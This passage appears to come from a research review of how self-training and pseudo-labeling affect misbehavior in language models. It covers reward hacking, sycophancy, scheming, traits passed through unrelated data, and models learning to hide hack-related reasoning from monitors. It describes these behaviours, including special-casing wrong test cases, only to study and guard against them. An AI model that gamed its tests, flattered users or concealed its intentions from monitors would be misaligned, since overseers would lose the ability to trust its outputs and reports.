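| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Greedy answers, no selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
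| Outside reward model | −6.2 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |

With diverse decoding, reward hacking fell by an average of 27.7 points, but individual runs varied widely. The standard deviation was 28.6 points, and in about one run in five reward hacking did not fall.

BCT and ACT appear to reduce reward hacking the most, but this may be because they damaged the models. On MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, models averaged 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They averaged 52% to 53% after the other five methods. A model that can no longer answer ordinary questions is unlikely to be good at exploiting a scoring rule. The size of the damage is uncertain because a second table, which lists MMLU scores by model, is hard to reconcile with these averages.

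The fall in emergent misalignment came mostly from milder cases, those rated between 20 and 40. Africa and Mani rescored 75 of the runs with other cutoffs and found that the share of answers rated below 20 had fallen by 1.6 percentage points and the share rated below 40 by 6.7.

### When the top-scored sample is the worst one

Africa and Mani prove a result about methods that sample several responses and keep the highest-scoring one. If the probability of misbehavior never falls as the score rises, the selected response misbehaves at least as often as a random one, and taking more samples never lowers the rate. If the probability never rises with the score, the selected response misbehaves at most as often as a random one, and taking more samples never raises the rate.

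The proof depends on how the top score behaves. The highest of k scores is below some value t only if all k scores are, so

P(highest score ≤ t) = P(one score ≤ t)^k

Drawing more samples therefore raises the top score, which raises the misbehavior rate if η increases with score and lowers it if η decreases. Suppose we rank all possible responses by score, and the chance of misbehavior rises evenly from 20% at the bottom to 80% at the top. A single sample then misbehaves 50% of the time, the highest-scoring of three 65%, and the highest-scoring of nine 74%. If the chance instead falls evenly from 80% at the bottom to 20% at the top, the rates are 50%, 35% and 26%.

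*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming* sampled 50 responses to each request from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the one that scored best on a measure that was easy to game, such as a keyword count or a length limit. After fine-tuning on these responses, the model gamed its instructions. A high score was partly a sign of gaming, so choosing the best-scoring responses also selected for gaming.

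The proposition applies to majority voting if we score each response by its answer's share of the vote. Sycophantic responses to a question all give the user's answer, while other mistakes are spread across many answers. If 40% of samples repeat the user's wrong answer, 35% are correct and the rest are scattered errors, a large vote selects the user's answer almost every time. Reward hacks can take many forms, so they are less likely to win the vote. This is only an inference, because the methods tested did not include majority voting.

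### Training with no selection

In Africa and Mani's experiments, scores had little relation to misbehavior. When they sorted responses into ten groups by score, the rate of misbehavior usually varied by less than 10 percentage points across the groups. In one case it ranged from 47% to 56%. If the rate changed evenly across the ranking in that case, picking the best of three responses would move the average by only 2.25 points. Picking the best of unlimited samples would move it by 4.5 points, which is too little to explain a fall of 27.7 points.

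The clearest exception was reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the top-scored responses hacked less. According to the proposition, selection should then reduce hacking, and hacking did fall. The paper's appendix says the slope predicts an increase, which seems to be a mistake.

Training on greedy answers reduced reward hacking in 14 of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 16 of 20. On average, it reduced reward hacking more than self-confidence, multi-view consistency and self-rewarding did, though the differences were not statistically significant. Among the five methods that produce pseudo-labels, only diverse decoding and self-refinement had larger average effects.

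Africa and Mani also varied the number of samples in three of the methods, using Llama-3.1-8B. With self-rewarding, reward hacking fell by 22.0 points with one sample and not at all with eight. With self-confidence, it fell by 17.1 points with one sample, 19.5 with four and 9.8 with sixteen. Nearly all the changes are multiples of 1/41, which suggests that each rate was calculated from about 41 responses, so a five-point difference is only about two responses. The experiment gives no sign that more selection helps, but it is too small to rank the settings.

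If selection didn't reduce reward hacking, something else about the retraining did. Africa and Mani suggest that the pseudo-labels as a whole differ from the model's usual output, and that this shift disrupts brittle behavior. A simpler possibility is forgetting, since the models had only recently learned to hack and any further fine-tuning might weaken that behavior. One result counts against simple forgetting. Replacing some of the pseudo-labels with answers from another 8-billion-parameter model made reward hacking fall further, while answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model made it fall less. But some of the reported falls are larger than the starting rate the paper gives, so only their direction is usable. Africa and Mani say a full causal account is still missing.

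### Whether selection causes the rise in sycophancy

Training on greedy answers left average sycophancy almost unchanged, while four of the five pseudo-labeling methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection drive the increase. They attribute the contrast with reward hacking to sycophantic responses following a fixed template of agreement and praise, while reward hacks varied a lot. The KL divergence between the pseudo-labels of an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model was also about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

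The evidence that selection is responsible is weak, though the explanation is plausible. Among these five methods, the two largest increases in sycophancy came from self-refinement and self-rewarding, which do not choose among samples. Diverse decoding does choose among samples, and it slightly lowered sycophancy. Training on greedy answers reduced sycophancy in only 6 of 20 runs, so it was not clearly harmless. In direct comparisons with greedy training, only multi-view consistency was significantly worse, and it only narrowly reached significance (p = 0.042). Several methods also sampled at a higher temperature, which could have affected the result independently of selection. Selection by the outside reward model gives the claim some support, since sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, but the average increase was just 1.5 points.

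The increase depends heavily on one model. Averaged over the five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 in the version trained to follow instructions. The average increase over all five smaller models was 4.2 points, so the other three must have averaged less than half a point. In each of the four models other than base Llama, at least one method lowered sycophancy, by 5 to 11 points.

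The protection in the instruction-tuned version was specific to sycophancy. Reward hacking fell by about the same amount in both versions, 16.0 points in the base model and 14.9 in the instruction-tuned one. Africa and Mani warn that developers often fine-tune base models before any training on human preferences, so the protection may come too late.

The effect of BCT and ACT also depends on how the model behaves before training. Earlier researchers used these methods to reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani explain that an ordinary model usually answers well when the prompt contains no misleading cue, so training it to answer the same way with the cue spreads good behavior. Their own models already misbehaved, so the same training could spread misbehavior instead.

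### Larger models, harmful requests and hidden aims

The results for the two 70-billion-parameter models differ from the rest. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22.2 points, and spurious correlations fell in nine, by 25.5. Sycophancy rose by 8.2 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the behavior harder to disrupt. But they used one random seed, so the ten runs for each fault come from only two faulty models, each retrained in five ways. A chance difference in how one of those models first learned to hack could affect five of the ten reward-hacking runs.

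Retraining also raised scores on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests on which a higher score means more harmful compliance, although nobody had targeted that behavior. The faulty models averaged 0.003 before retraining and 0.113 afterwards, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. (One passage in the paper's appendix has the scale backwards and describes the change as an improvement in safety.) A model can score near zero by refusing or by giving a useless answer, so some of the increase may come from models regaining the ability to write useful answers. A developer who checked only for reward hacking would have missed the increase.

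Africa and Mani did not test scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to hide different aims. They expect it to be a coherent fault, more like sycophancy than reward hacking. A scheming model would also try to make every sample acceptable, which would leave few for selection to reject.

### Accepted answers that teach a bad tendency

The faults in these experiments show up in the model's answers, so a good enough verifier could in principle reject them. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) asked whether rejecting every bad answer is enough. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by making an exception for the wrong one, which counted as a hack.

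The researchers generated solutions with a prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to make such exceptions, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, kept ones that were not hacks, and used a model as judge to remove any hacks that remained. They also checked many of the solutions by hand and caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions. Finally, they removed the prompt that encouraged hacking and fine-tuned the model on the honest solutions, just as STaR's rationalization step deletes the hint before training.

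The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. A copy trained on its own honest solutions with the original prompt left in place hacked less often, as expected. The problem was the reasoning that came with the solutions. In the final training data, 50% of the reasoning mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a special case to pass the test, then wrote a correct program. A filter that checks only the program accepts this response, so training reinforces the reasoning about the special case as well as the program.

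A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that with the encouraging prompt, 70% of responses reason about getting past the tests and 40% of those go on to hack, giving the observed 28%. The filter removes the hacks, but 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.30), or 58%, of the remaining responses still contain such reasoning. Now suppose that without the prompt, the model reasons this way 20% of the time and hacks in 40% of those cases, or 8% overall. Training might raise the share of responses with such reasoning to 58% and, because the examples all end honestly, halve the share of those that hack to 20%. The overall hacking rate would then rise from 8% to about 12%.

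The same data would have the opposite effect on a model that already hacked a lot. If it reasoned about the tests 90% of the time and hacked in 80% of those cases, its hacking rate might fall from 72% to 23%. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions, hacking similarly rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, training without the encouraging prompt still led to more hacking than training with it.

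The researchers also report that training on honest solutions without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on outright hacks with it. A reader objected that this comparison is misleading because a model trained with the prompt may learn to hack only when told to. The main finding doesn't depend on the comparison, but it is based on a small dataset and one kind of task, though the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

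The study did not include a model trained on the programs alone, without the reasoning. Several readers suggested this test, and Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable. Another reader pointed out that training on reasoning about hacks may not reinforce the computation that originally produced it, because training favors whatever change makes the same words easiest to produce. The experiment therefore shows that written reasoning matters, but not whether the model acquired the motive expressed in that reasoning.

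### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could notice the suspicious reasoning attached to an honest program, but training data can also pass on a trait without any visible sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. The effect persisted after the researchers filtered out references to the trait, and it also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers. Misaligned behavior could spread in the same way.

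The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Particle.news' secondhand summary, *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, reports that student models named owls over 60% of the time, against about 12% in the comparison.

The effect has an important limit. Cloud and colleagues found it only when the teacher and student shared the same base model. A short calculation suggests why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each weight. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by η·JᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The movement in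 the teacher's direction is proportional to

Δᵀ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of numbers. This is not guaranteed if the two models start from different weights. The calculation covers a teacher made by fine-tuning, but a prompt can also produce the teacher's preference for owls without changing its weights. Nature Asia's summary of the published paper describes the mechanism as unclear and notes that the traits tested, such as favorite animals and trees, were simple.

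Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), it appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so the effect is hard to study in the GPT models, where it is most reliable.

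Africa and Mani tried to include subliminal learning as a fifth fault but dropped it because fewer than 20% of 25 runs raised the target preference by more than 5%. This is weak evidence against the original finding, because their setup seems to have differed from training on numbers alone. Their appendix describes 50 training examples that openly gave "owl" as the model's favorite animal.

The shared-base condition is common in self-training, since STaR, ReST-EM and DeepSeek all restarted from the base model. If subliminal learning applies to bad tendencies that a later version picked up, restarting may not remove them, because the selected answers could pass them to the restarted model even if every answer is correct.

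### What a filter on answers can remove

The odds rule for imperfect verifiers applies to bad tendencies as well as to wrong answers. If 20% of responses have a tendency and the filter accepts 10% of those and 90% of the others, the tendency's share among accepted responses falls to 2.7%. If the filter instead accepts 90% of those and 60% of the others, as a grader that rewards flattery might, the share rises to 27%. Selecting answers can reduce a tendency only if the tendency makes acceptance less likely and some samples lack it. Sycophancy can fail the first condition. When a model thinks about hacking but writes an honest program, those thoughts barely affect acceptance. Scheming may fail both conditions.

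The rule describes the training data, but the trained model can differ from that data. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, the model hacked more after training, even though the training data contained no hacks.

A developer also can't find the verifier's mistakes by studying the training run alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this for a monitor with access to every prompt, response, verdict, parameter and gradient but no other information about which answers are correct. Suppose the verifier accepts two different responses to a question. The verdicts are the same whether both responses are correct or the second is a hack, so the rewards, the updates and the rest of the record are the same too. Telling these cases apart takes outside knowledge, such as an expert's opinion of the second response.

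### What checking the reasoning would change

Checking the reasoning as well as the answer adds some of that knowledge. In the hacking experiment, a check for any stated intention to pass the tests would have removed about a third of the training examples. Azarbal predicted that if selection halved the mentions of tests, the effect would shrink by 70% in other models but only 40% in GPT-4o-mini, where subliminal learning might also contribute because that model had written the solutions.

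*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured how much the quality of such a check matters, in a narrow task where a model had to explain a decision by citing the features behind it. With a reward based on an exact check of the explanation, the average score on new cases rose from 0.731 to 0.871 after 150 training steps. With a reward for the outcome alone, 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from, and the score fell to 0.714. A flawed check tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. It was easy to exploit, and the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered.

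Checking reasoning also carries a risk if developers repeatedly train against the check. A model that loses reward whenever it writes about hacking can learn either to stop hacking or to stop writing about it, and both earn the same reward. Azarbal mentioned such training as a possible remedy but noted that researchers regard it as a forbidden technique. Filtering a fixed dataset once puts less pressure on the model because it doesn't get repeated chances to learn what the check misses.

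Reading answers or reasoning would not catch a trait that passes through number sequences. Developers could train a student with a different base model from the teacher's, which seems to block the effect, or test the student's behavior directly. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing models again afterwards, at the size developers intend to deploy. For iterated amplification, this would mean testing each distilled model on tasks well outside its training tasks before it assists in the next round.
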